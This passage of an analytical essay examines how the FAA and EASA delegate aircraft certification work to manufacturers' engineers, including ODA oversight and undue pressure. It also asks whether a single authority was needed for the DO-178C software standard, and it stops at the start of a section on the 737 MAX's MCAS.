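The FAA also lacks expertise in some fields. In 1989 an internal review found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or verify compliance. The branches responsible for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans, more than branches with more familiar subjects, such as structures.

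### Downer's argument

Downer thinks the FAA would have to delegate even if it had unlimited money. He developed the argument in 2009 and published it as the journal article *Trust and technology* (2010).

Before the FAA certifies a jet engine, testers fire birds into it from a cannon while it runs at high speed. The birds have to hit the engine at its most vulnerable point, so engineers must first decide where that is. On most modern engines it is the front edge of the fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can shift the worst stress to another part. The FAA chose 200 knots for the test. Critics wanted 250, the speed limit for aircraft below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier, because the blade takes the largest slice of bird at the worst angle at around 200 knots. The pilots' union doubted this.

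No rule can settle a dispute like that, so someone has to use judgment. Downer argues that good judgment about a machine comes largely from working on it. Regulators don't build engines, so they turn to insiders who do. The FAA can still assess whether those insiders are competent and honest, so in his account it "quietly assesses the people who build aeroplanes in lieu of assessing actual aeroplanes". An engineer he interviewed said the best way to tell engineers who know their subject from those who merely "talk a good game" is to ask their peers.

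The FAA's software worksheet fits this description well. It has 25 criteria, and the available points add up as follows:

| What the worksheet scores | Points available |
|---|---|
| The company's experience with certification and software standards | 29 |
| Its ability to develop software | 44 |
| Its service history, quality assurance and support for designees | 42 |
| The system itself: complexity, novelty, tools and methods | 42 |
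| The designees: experience, independence, cooperation, workload | 55 |

Only 42 of the 212 points concern the system under review, and more than that concern the designees. A company could score zero for a highly complex and novel system and still reach 170 with full marks everywhere else, and any score above 130 reduces FAA involvement at level A from high to medium. The 2003 order typically restored high involvement if new technology raised a question of FAA policy. One criterion, worth up to ten points, requires someone to judge an engineer's character, because it grades a designee's "authority, autonomy, and independence" on a scale that runs from "None" through "Self-starter" to "Outgoing". Under the 2003 order, the project's own DER could also assess the project and the developer, so the FAA might decide whom to trust partly on information from the people it was evaluating.

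Software is easier for outsiders to check than a bird strike, though. The nose-lowering decision in the hypothetical airliner depends on three conditions, and four test cases are enough to show that each one works. A competent software engineer who has never seen the aircraft can confirm in a few minutes that the company ran those cases and got the right results. DO-178C requires companies to trace each requirement to its tests, so a stranger can follow the work. Even a perfect score on the worksheet leaves level A software at medium involvement, so trust can reduce oversight only so far.

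But the trail begins with a requirement, and someone has to decide whether it is right. For example, they must judge at what speed the software should lower the nose, how far, and how many sensors must agree first. The answers depend on how this particular aircraft flies and how its pilots react when something goes wrong. A team can satisfy all 71 objectives and still deliver software that perfectly implements a dangerous requirement. The severity classification behind the software level can also be wrong even when the team meets every objective. To challenge either one, an FAA engineer needs the kind of knowledge that Downer attributes to insiders. His argument is therefore strong for judgments about what the software should do, but much weaker for checks on whether the code does it.

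Downer's claim that money would not solve the problem is harder to test. The rising ratio of designees to staff and the 747-400 case are consistent with it, but they are also consistent with the FAA having too few engineers. The FAA could hire people with a DER's experience. Downer would presumably answer that such knowledge comes from working closely with a particular system, and that engineers begin to lose it once they leave the company. That seems likely for the newest technology, but a larger and more experienced staff could still challenge more of the insiders' conclusions.

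### Warnings before the 737 MAX

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, reviewed aircraft certification in 1980 and concluded that the adequacy of a design "cannot be legislated in minute detail" (quoted in Downer). Drawing on the same review, Downer writes that designees were meant to supply hands-on knowledge, while the FAA was meant to design the tests, set the criteria for analyzing them and make the final decision on compliance.

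The review implied that if detailed rules cannot ensure a safe design, safety depends on the judgment of the people applying them, so the FAA needed staff who could design a good test and recognize a bad result. At the time it had one employee for every three designees. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that FAA staff lacked the expertise to make good technological judgments, and in 1993 the GAO found that the agency was increasingly delegating tasks it had traditionally kept.

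In 2004 the GAO reviewed the FAA's supervision of its designees. If Downer is right, this supervision matters a great deal, because the FAA protects the public mainly by choosing and watching the right people. According to AINonline, auditors found that some inspectors had too much work to carry out the required surveillance, and urged the FAA to make sure its staff consistently followed its oversight policy. Gilbert, in *GAO Criticizes FAA Designee Oversight Efforts*, reports that inconsistent and incomplete oversight made it harder for the FAA to ensure that designees met federal standards. The agency's databases on designees were also incomplete.

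The GAO did not find a direct link between the inconsistent oversight and specific safety problems. Its review covered every kind of designee, so the finding may be weak evidence about software DERs. The finding is also only mildly reassuring, because airliner crashes are rare and poor records on designees would make a link hard to detect. In testimony to Congress in 2005, the GAO again reported inadequate evaluation and limited data in the designee programs.

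## Delegation to companies: the FAA's ODA and EASA's design organisation approval

In October 2005, a year after the GAO criticized the FAA's supervision of its designees, the FAA published a rule that it hoped would reduce the number of individuals it had to supervise. *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) lets the agency grant a company an organization designation authorization (ODA), under which the company does certification work on the FAA's behalf and chooses the engineers who do it. Europe's counterpart is EASA's design organisation approval (DOA). In both, the authority mainly assesses a company's system for checking its own designs. The legal difference is that an ODA company's engineers make findings for the government, while a DOA holder declares in its own name that its design complies.

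### What the 2005 rule changed

In the 1950s the FAA's predecessor began delegating certification work to manufacturers of small airplanes, engines and propellers. In the 1960s the FAA let some airlines and repair stations approve modifications to existing designs, and in 1978 it let them use their own data for major repairs. Each of these programs had its own rules until the 2005 rule replaced them with a single program. Companies that already held delegated authority had three years from November 2006 to switch.

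The rule also widened what the FAA could delegate and to whom. A company no longer needed an FAA certificate to qualify, although most of the available functions still required one. The FAA removed its list of functions from the rule, so it can now delegate anything the statute allows. One commenter asked for a list of inherently governmental functions that the FAA could never delegate. The FAA declined, saying that its regulations define only what designees may do. The practical limits are therefore in FAA orders and each company's procedures, which the agency can revise without a new rule.

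The biggest change for airliner manufacturers was who picks the people. An FAA office appoints each DER. Under an ODA, according to slides in the FAA's *General ODA Outreach*, the agency appoints the company and authorizes its functions, and the company selects, manages and trains its own people and keeps their records. Boeing, Piper Aircraft and the Aerospace Industries Association thought the FAA should not review individual members at all, because that contradicted the idea of overseeing a system. The FAA answered that it would review each company's choices until the company had shown it could choose well. (Congress later reversed this for aircraft designers: under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, the FAA has had to approve newly selected members since January 2022.)

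The 2005 rule moves the FAA a step further from the engineering. If Downer is right that the agency mainly judges the people who build aircraft, then under this rule it evaluates how well a company judges those people.

Companies are not required to have an ODA, and the FAA can turn down a qualified applicant if it does not need the function delegated. It can also withdraw the authorization for any reason, and the company cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals when the FAA revokes a certificate. A company without an ODA can still ask the FAA to do the approvals itself.

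The FAA estimated that switching to an ODA would cost a large company that already had delegated authority an extra $13,480 at the start and $13,450 a year. Boeing first said the agency's estimates were ten times too low, then explained that it had counted the total cost and accepted the FAA's figures for the extra cost. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of an airliner program, so the large manufacturers had little financial reason to resist.

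### The unit and its manual

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) distinguishes the ODA holder, which is the company, from the ODA unit, an identifiable group of two or more people within the company who do the FAA's work. The unit needs at least one administrator and enough experienced staff for its functions. On the hypothetical airliner with the nose-lowering software, one unit member might accept the software test results and another the analysis of the elevator hinge. While doing this work, they act for the FAA and are legally distinct from their employer, though they may return to the company's ordinary design work the same day.

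The FAA must approve the company's procedures manual before it grants an ODA. The manual lists the functions the unit may perform and the steps for each, and the unit has no authority to perform any others. It also covers the experience each position requires, how the company appoints and trains members, and how it audits the unit. The company can make certain kinds of changes to the manual on its own if the manual describes them, but the FAA must approve all other changes in advance.

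The FAA can also reserve particular findings for itself, and unit members may not issue an approval until it has made them. It could, for example, delegate most findings on the airliner and keep those on the nose-lowering function. But the FAA has to know early that the function deserves attention, and much of what it knows about a new design comes from the manufacturer.

The company must give unit members enough authority to do the work and must tell the FAA within 48 hours of any change that could affect its ability to meet the rule. It keeps the data behind each design approval for as long as the authorization lasts. The FAA may inspect its facilities, products and records at any time, for any reason.

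### Who audits the unit

The company audits its own ODA unit and keeps the results for five years. Some commenters wanted a two-year limit. The FAA planned to evaluate each company every two years, so the shorter limit could have let a company discard an audit before the FAA saw whether it had fixed the problems.

An FAA organization management team oversees each ODA. Until October 2025, FAA policy required regular audits by the team and annual supervision records. Under the replacement, described in the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), the team spreads its checks over one to four years, depending on how complex the company's authorization is and how well the company has performed. The team checks eight parts of the company's system, including its manual, training and handling of corrective actions.

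The team decides how many checks a delegated function needs based on how severe a mistake in it would be and how likely one is. It measures likelihood by counting the company's unfinished corrective actions, giving extra weight to systemic problems. It then adjusts the number of checks for the size of the group doing the work, so larger groups get more.

This makes more sense than checking good and bad companies equally often. But if nobody has found a company's problems, it has no corrective actions outstanding, and the formula will rate it as a good performer. The FAA's own checks could find those problems, but good performers get fewer checks. The new policy also makes on-site surveillance optional for the team's engineers, who would be the most likely to notice a technical mistake that doesn't show up in the paperwork.

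### Undue pressure

A unit member takes instructions from the company as its employee but has to resist them when acting for the authority. Undue pressure is the employer's interference with the member's judgment in that second role. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) treats it as a form of "interference", which Congress defined in the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*.

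The FAA's definition of interference covers blatant or egregious behavior, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the member improperly. It also covers giving the member additional duties that conflict with the delegated work, regardless of intent. The agency also counts reprisals, such as cutting someone's pay or moving them to another site because they reported interference or considered reporting it.

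The "blatant or egregious" standard is hard to meet, and a manager who quietly reminds an engineer that the company pays her salary might not meet it. The FAA's regulation is broader, because it requires the company to ensure that no interference affects delegated work. But Congress's civil penalty for individual supervisors at airliner manufacturers depends on the narrower definition.

Ordinary schedule pressure is legitimate, and every aircraft program has it. Suppose a unit member is reviewing the tests of the nose-lowering software, and a program manager emails her each morning to ask whether she has finished, because the first flight is ten days away. He never asks for a particular answer, and she can meet the deadline by rejecting the data. But suppose the review takes three weeks of full-time work, and the company has put her half-time on another aircraft. She can then finish by the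 deadline only if she skips records. Nobody has threatened her, but her other duties conflict with her work for the FAA. That is interference whatever the manager intended, and an investigator who read only the emails would miss it.

A conflict of interest can exist even when nobody has done anything wrong. Gary Leff, in an October 2025 opinion piece reposted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, notes that a unit member's pay, performance reviews and promotions come from the company whose projects the member approves. Suppose every employee gets a bonus if the airliner is certified by December, and nobody mentions it to the unit. A general bonus is neither a threat nor a conflicting duty, so the statutory definition probably does not cover it, but it is still a reason to worry about a close judgment that a unit member makes in November.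 Disciplining a manager would not help, because no manager did anything, so the company would have to exclude unit members from the bonus plan.

Capture is a failure of the authority itself, which starts to favor the industry's interests over the public's. Suppose a unit member doubts that pilots would react to a false nose-down command as fast as the company assumes, and she tells the FAA. The FAA team, which has worked with this manufacturer for ten years, sides with the company. Nobody interfered with her, and the team may be right, since it may know the simulator results better than she does. Regulators who depend on insiders' knowledge will often agree with them for good reasons, so one decision cannot show whether the company persuaded the team or captured it. A long record of the team siding with the company over the objections of the FAA's own engineers would be much stronger evidence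 of capture.

Regulatory capture and managers' pressure on unit members call for different remedies. Protecting unit members does not address capture, and a strict, independent FAA could still receive bad findings from engineers who fear their managers.

### EASA's design organisation approval

European law makes the company responsible from the start. The EU's certification rules, called Part 21 like the American ones, generally require a company to hold a DOA before it can get a type certificate for an airliner. A company that meets the requirements is entitled to a DOA. An American company doesn't need an ODA to get a type certificate for an airliner, and it has no right to one.

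To earn a DOA, a company must show that it has a sound system for designing aircraft and checking that the designs comply. The system includes two kinds of independent check. Compliance verification engineers examine the evidence for each requirement and sign it if they agree it shows compliance. They are usually company employees, but they cannot verify documents they wrote themselves. A separate monitoring function audits whether the company follows its procedures and whether the procedures are good enough. If a verification engineer signs a flawed analysis of the nose-lowering software, the monitors might discover that she had too little time or the wrong training, but they are unlikely to discover the flaw itself because they don't redo the engineering.

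When the work is finished, the company declares that it has demonstrated compliance with the certification basis and has found no feature that would make the aircraft unsafe. EASA then decides whether to issue the type certificate.

A DOA also gives the company privileges to make some decisions without going to EASA each time. It can classify design changes as major or minor, under procedures EASA has agreed, and approve the minor ones itself. It can also approve certain repairs and, within limits set by EASA, certain major changes. The classification privilege is significant because EASA may not see a change wrongly classified as minor until an audit, if at all. The FAA, by contrast, can reject a DER's judgment on whether a change is major or minor.

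### Level of involvement

EASA doesn't check everything in a type certification project either. Under EU rules adopted in 2019, it sets its "level of involvement" according to risk. The applicant divides the project into groups of related compliance work and proposes how closely EASA should look at each. EASA makes its own assessment of how likely the company is to have missed a failure to comply, and how much that would matter for safety. A mistake is more likely if the design is novel or complex or if the company has a weak record in that field. EASA's guidance sorts the groups into four classes. EASA checks none of the evidence in the lowest class, but in the highest it reviews a large amount of data, interprets test results in detail and takes part in many of the tests.

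An experienced manufacturer that reuses a proven cabin-lighting controller would probably be placed in the lowest class. The nose-lowering function, whose failure could be catastrophic, would be placed in or near the highest. The FAA's 2003 worksheet followed the same logic. Both schemes have the weakness that the applicant supplies the first description of what is novel. If the company presents the nose-lowering function as a small extension of an older system, EASA's engineers have to recognize that this description is wrong.

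### Whose finding it is

Suppose a company engineer wrongly accepts the evidence for the nose-lowering software, and nobody at the authority looks at it. In the United States, the engineer is a unit member acting as a representative of the FAA, so the government has wrongly found the design compliant. In Europe, the verification engineer acts for the company, so the company has made a mistaken declaration, and EASA has relied on it in issuing the certificate.

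An error endangers passengers equally under either system, but the legal difference affects who answers for it and how the law protects the engineer. American law can treat a manager who pressures a unit member as interfering with the government's work. A European verification engineer does the company's own work, so her protection comes mainly from the independence that EASA requires of the company's checking system. A company can also challenge the revocation of a DOA before EASA's Board of Appeal because it holds that approval in its own right, whereas an ODA is a delegation that the FAA can take back.

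The United States considered a model closer to Europe's. In 2003 Congress told the FAA to create design organization certificates, which would have given companies privileges like those of delegated organizations, but with the legal status of a certificate. The FAA cited this in 2005 as evidence that Congress supported overseeing systems. It still based the ODA on delegation. It also did not plan to let a DOA holder's approvals count within an ODA, or an ODA holder's approvals count within a DOA, unless it and EASA agreed.

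| | DER | ODA unit member | DOA compliance verification engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the person | The FAA, often after the employer nominates them | The company; the FAA must now also approve members at aircraft designers | The company, under a system EASA has approved |
| Who pays | The employer or client | The company | The company |
| Whom the person represents | The FAA | The FAA | The company |
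| What the authority still sees | The DER's forms, and as much of the data as its engineers choose to examine | Findings it reserves, records it samples and the company's audit results | The certification program, the evidence it chooses to review and the organization's audits |
| How authority is withdrawn | The FAA ends the appointment; a company DER also loses it on leaving the employer | The company removes the member, or the FAA suspends or ends the whole ODA | The company removes the engineer, or EASA limits, suspends or revokes the DOA |

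### The argument over ODA

In 2005, the FAA justified the rule mainly as a way to reduce its workload. Aviation was growing faster than the agency, and overseeing one organization takes less effort than overseeing each of its engineers. The FAA said it would spend the time saved on the work most critical to safety. Manufacturers agreed, and expected faster approvals. The president of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association called the rule "a win-win situation for both the FAA and industry" (GAMA, 2005). The FAA still makes the same argument. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses, quotes the agency as saying that managing organizations is more efficient than managing many individual designees. NATA expects ODAs to replace designees over time.

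A better argument for ODA is that it makes the company accountable. If a manager pushes a company DER into approving bad data, the most direct action the FAA can take against its delegate is to end the DER's appointment, which punishes the person who was pushed. Under an ODA the company holds the authority, so the FAA can suspend that authority and delay every program that depends on it.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, which also represents the FAA's certification engineers, opposed the rule. So did the Professional Airways Systems Specialists, a union that represents FAA inspectors. The FAA's published response summarizes opponents' arguments without attributing any to either union. Several opponents pointed to past failures by designees, and more than one wanted the FAA to hire inspectors instead. One commenter warned that checking systems would reduce the agency's specific,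 technical oversight and in time make flying less safe.

The FAA replied that the critics were exaggerating because they did not know how many approvals designees handled without trouble. It said that organizations with delegated authority had produced approvals as good as its own, but it gave no figures, and the GAO had just found its records on designees incomplete. The FAA's reply to the technical objection was weaker still. It said that a systems approach was efficient and produced approvals that complied with the rules, but FAA engineers who review less of the engineering are less able to tell whether an approval complies.

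Leff raised a different objection in 2025. He expects ODAs to push out consultant DERs, who work for many clients and have to keep the FAA's trust to stay in business. ODA unit members depend on one employer, and he cites Boeing's ODA, where investigators found that managers had pressed engineers to approve work quickly. He concedes that an organization has documented procedures and makes it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong. In 2005 the FAA did not expect the program to significantly reduce the number of consultant DERs.

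The accountability argument is also weaker for larger ODAs. If the FAA suspends a small repair company's authorization, it can do the work itself or send it to a DER. But suspending a large manufacturer's authorization would leave the FAA with thousands of tasks that it delegated because it lacked the people to do them. A manufacturer that knows this has less reason to fear suspension, so in practice the FAA's main sanctions against a large ODA are narrower, such as withdrawing a single function or fining a supervisor.

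## Whether a single authority was a precondition for DO-178C

Even when the FAA can't realistically suspend a large manufacturer's delegated authority, it can still withhold the type certificate that the manufacturer needs. The case for calling this power a precondition for DO-178C has four premises:

1. No airliner may fly without an authority's approval.
2. The authority recognizes one document for software, and anyone who prefers another method must prove that it is equivalent.
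3. Delegates make it possible to check compliance on the scale of a whole airliner.
4. Without these arrangements, manufacturers would not have accepted a document that costs so much to follow.

Premises 1 to 3 describe how certification works and are mostly accurate. The argument also depends on premise 4, which is about how manufacturers would have behaved without certification. That is much harder to know.

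The argument also doesn't distinguish between engineers writing DO-178C, companies adopting it, and developers following it rigorously. An authority could be essential to one of these and irrelevant to another. For instance, an industry could write an excellent standard without any government involvement and then mostly ignore it.

### What the power to refuse explains

Congress bans flying without a certificate, so an airliner manufacturer can't avoid the FAA, and premise 1 is secure. But the FAA's power to refuse certificates doesn't explain why approval is so demanding. It already had that power in 1982, when RTCA published the original DO-178, and that document was vague. It set no specific objectives, gave applicants no guidance on how to succeed, and asked only that they meet its intent (Elliott, 2011, *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*).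 Ten years later, DO-178B had 66 objectives for level A software (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). Something other than the power to refuse approval must have made the document stricter.

Premise 2 is accurate too. A company proposing an alternative has no failure rate to match. It must show that its method satisfies the "intent" of the objective it replaces, but John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, points out that DO-178B rarely states the intent. His example is level A's coverage testing, the kind that took four test cases for the nose-lowering decision. Engineers must derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Besides making the testing thorough, this checks that the requirements are detailed enough, since full coverage is possible only if they are about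 as detailed as the code. It also reveals any code that no requirement calls for. A company that substituted another kind of thorough testing could lose both of these further benefits without noticing.

Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check programs, ran into this problem. Some companies used them on aircraft software, but Rushby reports that they had difficulty getting credit for it, meaning relief from some of the testing otherwise required. Much of DO-178B's language on verification uses the word "test", and a proof isn't a test. The committee eventually wrote a formal methods supplement to DO-178C.

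An authority could regulate without recognizing one standard for everybody. Some regulators ask for a safety case, an argument for why the evidence shows a particular system to be safe. Rushby thinks a good safety case can give stronger assurance at lower cost, because its writers can leave out work that doesn't matter for that system. But a regulator may accept a bad one. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. A standard at least sets a minimum that many people have debated.

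Premise 3 fits the United States better than Europe. The FAA doesn't charge applicants for its services and relies on delegates, whereas the European authorities charge a fee. Manufacturers in both places follow the same document, so it can't depend on American-style delegates. But Europe also leaves most of the detailed checking to company engineers, so a more accurate premise would be that people inside the industry have to check most of the work, whoever they legally represent.

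### Who wrote the document

One objection to the claim that a single authority was a precondition for DO-178C is that an industry committee of volunteers wrote the standard. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Upgrade to DO-178B certification*, Cyrille Comar of the toolmaker AdaCore described the FAA as only one of the participants in the revision, alongside EASA, avionics companies and tool providers.

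The authorities did more than attend, however. Elliott writes that both the FAA and EASA wanted a revision in 2004. Pothon reproduces the committee's terms of reference, which required it to coordinate with a team of software specialists from the certification authorities. One goal of the revision was to gather guidance scattered across FAA orders, that team's papers and EASA's certification review items into a single agreed text. Some of the material behind DO-178C therefore came from officials who had already been asking applicants to follow it, project by project, and who could refuse approval.

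The FAA also reserved the right, in its 2017 circular, to publish its own rules on which software level a given severity of failure requires. Those rules would take precedence over DO-178C's section on the subject.

Elliott, who worked at Boeing, describes problems in the 1980s that explain DO-178B's stricter text better than official pressure alone does. After DO-178A came out in 1985, many companies began producing avionics software for the first time, with little idea of how to satisfy the document. Entire projects failed because applicants and authorities did not understand each other, and authorities in different regions certified software in widely different ways. The committee that began work on DO-178B in 1989 asked for more documentation, defined the development process more rigorously and put more weight on testing against requirements.

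If Elliott is right, manufacturers had their own reason to want a precise document. A company can budget for an exacting standard that it knows in advance, but not for a late refusal. On this view, manufacturers accepted a great deal of paperwork under DO-178B in exchange for predictability. But the unpredictability came from officials who could refuse approval, so manufacturers would have had little reason to accept the paperwork without those officials. Elliott's account is a few slides from one engineer, and other participants might remember events differently.

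His account also bears on the objection that several authorities exist. In Europe, national authorities were still certifying aircraft when DO-178B came out, and it had to resolve disagreements between authorities, among other problems. A manufacturer facing several authorities that disagreed about software had good reason to want one text they would all accept. The claim is therefore compatible with several authorities, as long as each market has one that the manufacturer can't avoid.

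### Standards without a gatekeeper

Two other standards give some idea of what happens where nobody has the FAA's power. IEC 61508 is a general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, such as the equipment that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles.

| Standard | Who judges compliance before use | What a company risks by not following it |
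|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | The certification authority or its delegates | Refusal of the certificate, unless it proves another method equivalent |
| ISO 26262, in the United States | The carmaker, or an assessor that it or its customer chooses | Lost contracts, and a weaker position in a recall or lawsuit |
| IEC 61508 | It varies by country and industry: the customer, a private testing company or a regulator | Mostly lost customers, and in some industries trouble with a regulator |

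American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't include ISO 26262. The government's road safety agency can order a recall once cars are on the road, but it doesn't approve designs beforehand. An equipment maker seeking IEC 61508 certification can often hire another testing company if it dislikes the first one's verdict, whereas an airliner manufacturer can't replace the FAA.

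These examples count heavily against the idea that only an authority can get a demanding standard written. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, note that ISO 26262, like DO-178C, contains many requirements for checking that software is correct. It also includes a process for assessing hazards, which DO-178C leaves to other documents. The evidence calls for some caution, though, because both standards came after DO-178B, so their writers could learn from aviation. The international committee behind ISO 26262 was also writing for an industry in which European governments approve types of car before sale.

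A single authority matters for adoption because manufacturers compete on cost. Suppose two manufacturers sell similar airliners, and one pays for level A work on its flight controls while the other does half as much. The airline can't see the difference, and the careful company has higher costs. Even a manufacturer that believes in the standard has a reason to cut back if its rival does. An authority that refuses to certify an aircraft until its manufacturer has done the work removes that reason. Carmakers have the same incentive to cut back and fewer restraints, although many write ISO 26262 into contracts with their suppliers, and so to some extent enforce the standard themselves.

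There is a hint that aviation companies don't take on this work eagerly. While the committee was finishing DO-178C, Military & Aerospace Electronics carried a prediction that companies might rush to start projects under the old edition to avoid being first through the new one. Such a rush would make sense only if it mattered which edition the authorities chose. But this was only a prediction, and reluctance to go first is weaker than reluctance to do the work at all.

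A much better test would compare how carefully companies follow a standard with and without outside certifiers. It would look for an effect that Graydon and Holloway raise only as a supposition. Developers who know that outsiders will audit them may use better practices than developers assessed by their own company, even if both groups follow the same methods on paper. Premise 4 relies on this effect.

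A regulator's power to refuse approval isn't enough by itself. Rushby writes in *Explaining Software Certification* that certification seems to work for passenger aircraft, trains and nuclear power, but perhaps less well for medical devices. Many medical devices in the United States also need a regulator's permission before sale. One explanation, from Rushby's 2011 paper, is that passenger aircraft are all fundamentally alike and change in steps ten or twenty years apart, so one slowly revised standard suits them, whereas medical devices vary enormously.

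### Liability, insurance and airline customers

Manufacturers have reasons to avoid crashes whatever the authority does. Victims' families sue, insurers raise premiums, airlines can buy from a competitor, and airliner accidents are widely publicized. If these pressures were strong enough, companies would have adopted something like DO-178C anyway, and the FAA would only have endorsed it.

However, these pressures mostly act after a crash. A company that skips its independent reviews saves money this year, while the fault it misses may not appear for twenty years, if ever. By then the managers who made the saving have probably left. Airlines and insurers could act earlier, but they would need someone to inspect the software for them. In the eighteenth century, merchants and underwriters in London set up the body that became Lloyd's Register to inspect and grade ships. Aviation insurers might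 have set up a similar body if governments hadn't done so first. But an inspector whose approval every manufacturer needed would effectively be a certification authority, so this possibility counts against the need for a *public* authority more than against the need for a gatekeeper.

The industry's own habits may matter more than lawsuits. Rushby credits aviation's investigators, whose reports on accidents and incidents search impartially for causes and inform later standards. Relatively few companies build aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a culture of safety, so he expects them to follow a standard's purpose and not just its letter. Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus also work closely with suppliers, which reduces the chance that a problem between two systems is missed. They also test complete systems extensively without claiming credit for it under DO-178B.

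At a 2014 workshop on whether software safety standards work, which Graydon and Holloway organized, several participants went further. They thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. That seems likely, but certification is mainly for the teams the FAA has to worry about, such as a supplier on its first avionics contract or an experienced team whose budget has just shrunk. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard, or the regime that enforces it, may work partly by keeping incompetent developers out and by giving certifiers leverage to insist on a safer design or better tools.

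In 2011 Rushby worried about this kind of supplier. Manufacturers had outsourced a lot of software to companies in countries without a tradition of safety culture, and were monitoring those suppliers less closely than before. The suppliers' DERs were outside consultants who might know less about the system. If culture produced most of the rigor, software from the new suppliers should be worse even when it passes the same reviews, but if outside checking did, the change should matter much less. Researchers can't easily tell which is true because the companies don't publish their internal data.

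### Whether DO-178C makes software safe

The case that the standard works begins with the accident record. Rushby writes that by 2011 nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Warning systems that depend on software had also largely ended accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Those accidents used to cause half of all aviation deaths. The 737 MAX crashes came later, and they break the record only if crashes count as software errors when the software did what its requirements specified.

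Graydon and Holloway find the argument from history unconvincing. Careful developers might produce both good paperwork and safe software, in which case the paperwork would contribute little to safety. Nobody has measured how closely conformance correlates with safety. Accidents are rare, companies have used several editions of the standard, and anecdotes about lenient assessors suggest that "compliant" means different things on different projects.

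Rushby tries to work out how much of the record DO-178B could explain. He calls software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long anyone uses it. A program that faithfully implements a dangerous requirement is therefore imperfect. Perfect software never fails, which gives:

chance of failure ≤ (chance that the software is imperfect) × (chance that it fails if it is imperfect)

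The nuclear industry assumes that its protection software is imperfect and runs enough random tests to show that the software fails less than once in a thousand demands. Aircraft certification instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the estimated chance of failure depends only on how likely the software is to be imperfect. If the record shows that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, DO-178B must be reducing the chance of imperfection to about one in a billion.

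Rushby doubts that. He cites one accident with serious injuries and several incidents in which software played a part, and the software involved had flown far less than a billion hours. He thinks the real failure rate may be around one in ten million hours, or worse. He also thinks that all the extra system testing could plausibly keep the chance that imperfect software fails below one in a thousand. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about a one in ten thousand chance that the software is imperfect, which is 100,000 times worse than the record alone would suggest. The formula applies to single demands while the aviation figures are rates per hour, a mismatch he acknowledges, so the direction of the estimate is more trustworthy than its size.

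Rushby reports that essentially all flight software failures come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178B mostly concerns whether the code matches its requirements, so this is decent evidence that it does that job, though Rushby adds that it does so at great cost. It protects much less against wrong requirements.

Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, found the same limit when they reconstructed DO-178C's unstated argument for the FAA. The argument's central step is that if the requirements include everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe enough. This inference from correctness to safety fails in general, and holds in aviation only because a separate safety process is supposed to supply the right requirements and software level. They also noted that no objective directly requires a company to show that its requirements are complete.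 Members of the DO-178C committee had agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why, and less still about which software levels each one should apply to.

Holloway and Graydon judged the main argument generally adequate in the abstract. They could not judge many of the supporting steps that way, because their adequacy depends on a particular project's requirements and test results. They see this as a possible justification for the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. The finding also slightly supports the claim that a single authority was a precondition, because if nobody can tell from DO-178C alone whether following it is enough, someone with the power to reject a project has to examine each one.

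Dodd and Habli (2012), in *Safety certification of airborne software*, used company data that most researchers lack, covering 58 software releases from 9 aerospace projects, to test a statistical method for predicting whether software was ready for its certification audit. They concluded that the method can help predict the outcome. The study can't show whether DO-178B prevents accidents, because passing an audit isn't the same as being safe. But Dodd and Habli call the audit results unpredictable, which suggests that the audits aren't a formality and that companies have to take them seriously. Some of the unpredictability may come from assessors interpreting the objectives differently, however, which would be less reassuring.

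### Necessary, sufficient or enabling

The power to refuse approval did not by itself ensure stringent software assurance. The FAA had that power both when DO-178 was vague and when it approved the 737 MAX.

A demanding document can be written without a single authority, as ISO 26262 shows, although certification authorities' objections on earlier projects probably explain much of what DO-178B and DO-178C contain. Getting every airliner manufacturer to adopt the document probably did require a body whose approval they all needed, because otherwise each company would have had to trust its rivals to bear the same costs. That body did not have to be the only one in the world, and it might not have had to be a government.

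For rigorous work, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that a single authority helped. It gave careful engineers a reason for thorough work that their managers had to accept, and it gave assessors a way to stop careless companies. It is unknown how much of this care would have survived without it. The nearest test is the American car industry, which has a similar standard but no official who must approve designs. But comparing how thoroughly the two industries do the work would require records that companies in both prefer to keep private.

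## What failed in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Companies rarely let outsiders read their certification records, but investigators read many of Boeing's after two new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard. Staff of the U.S. House transportation committee alone collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The records let investigators trace one dangerous flight-control function from its first design to its approval and see which decisions the FAA had delegated.

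### MCAS and the two crashes

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function that ran in the 737 MAX's flight control computer. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 model and positioned them differently. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS because of these changes, to keep the aircraft handling like earlier 737s.

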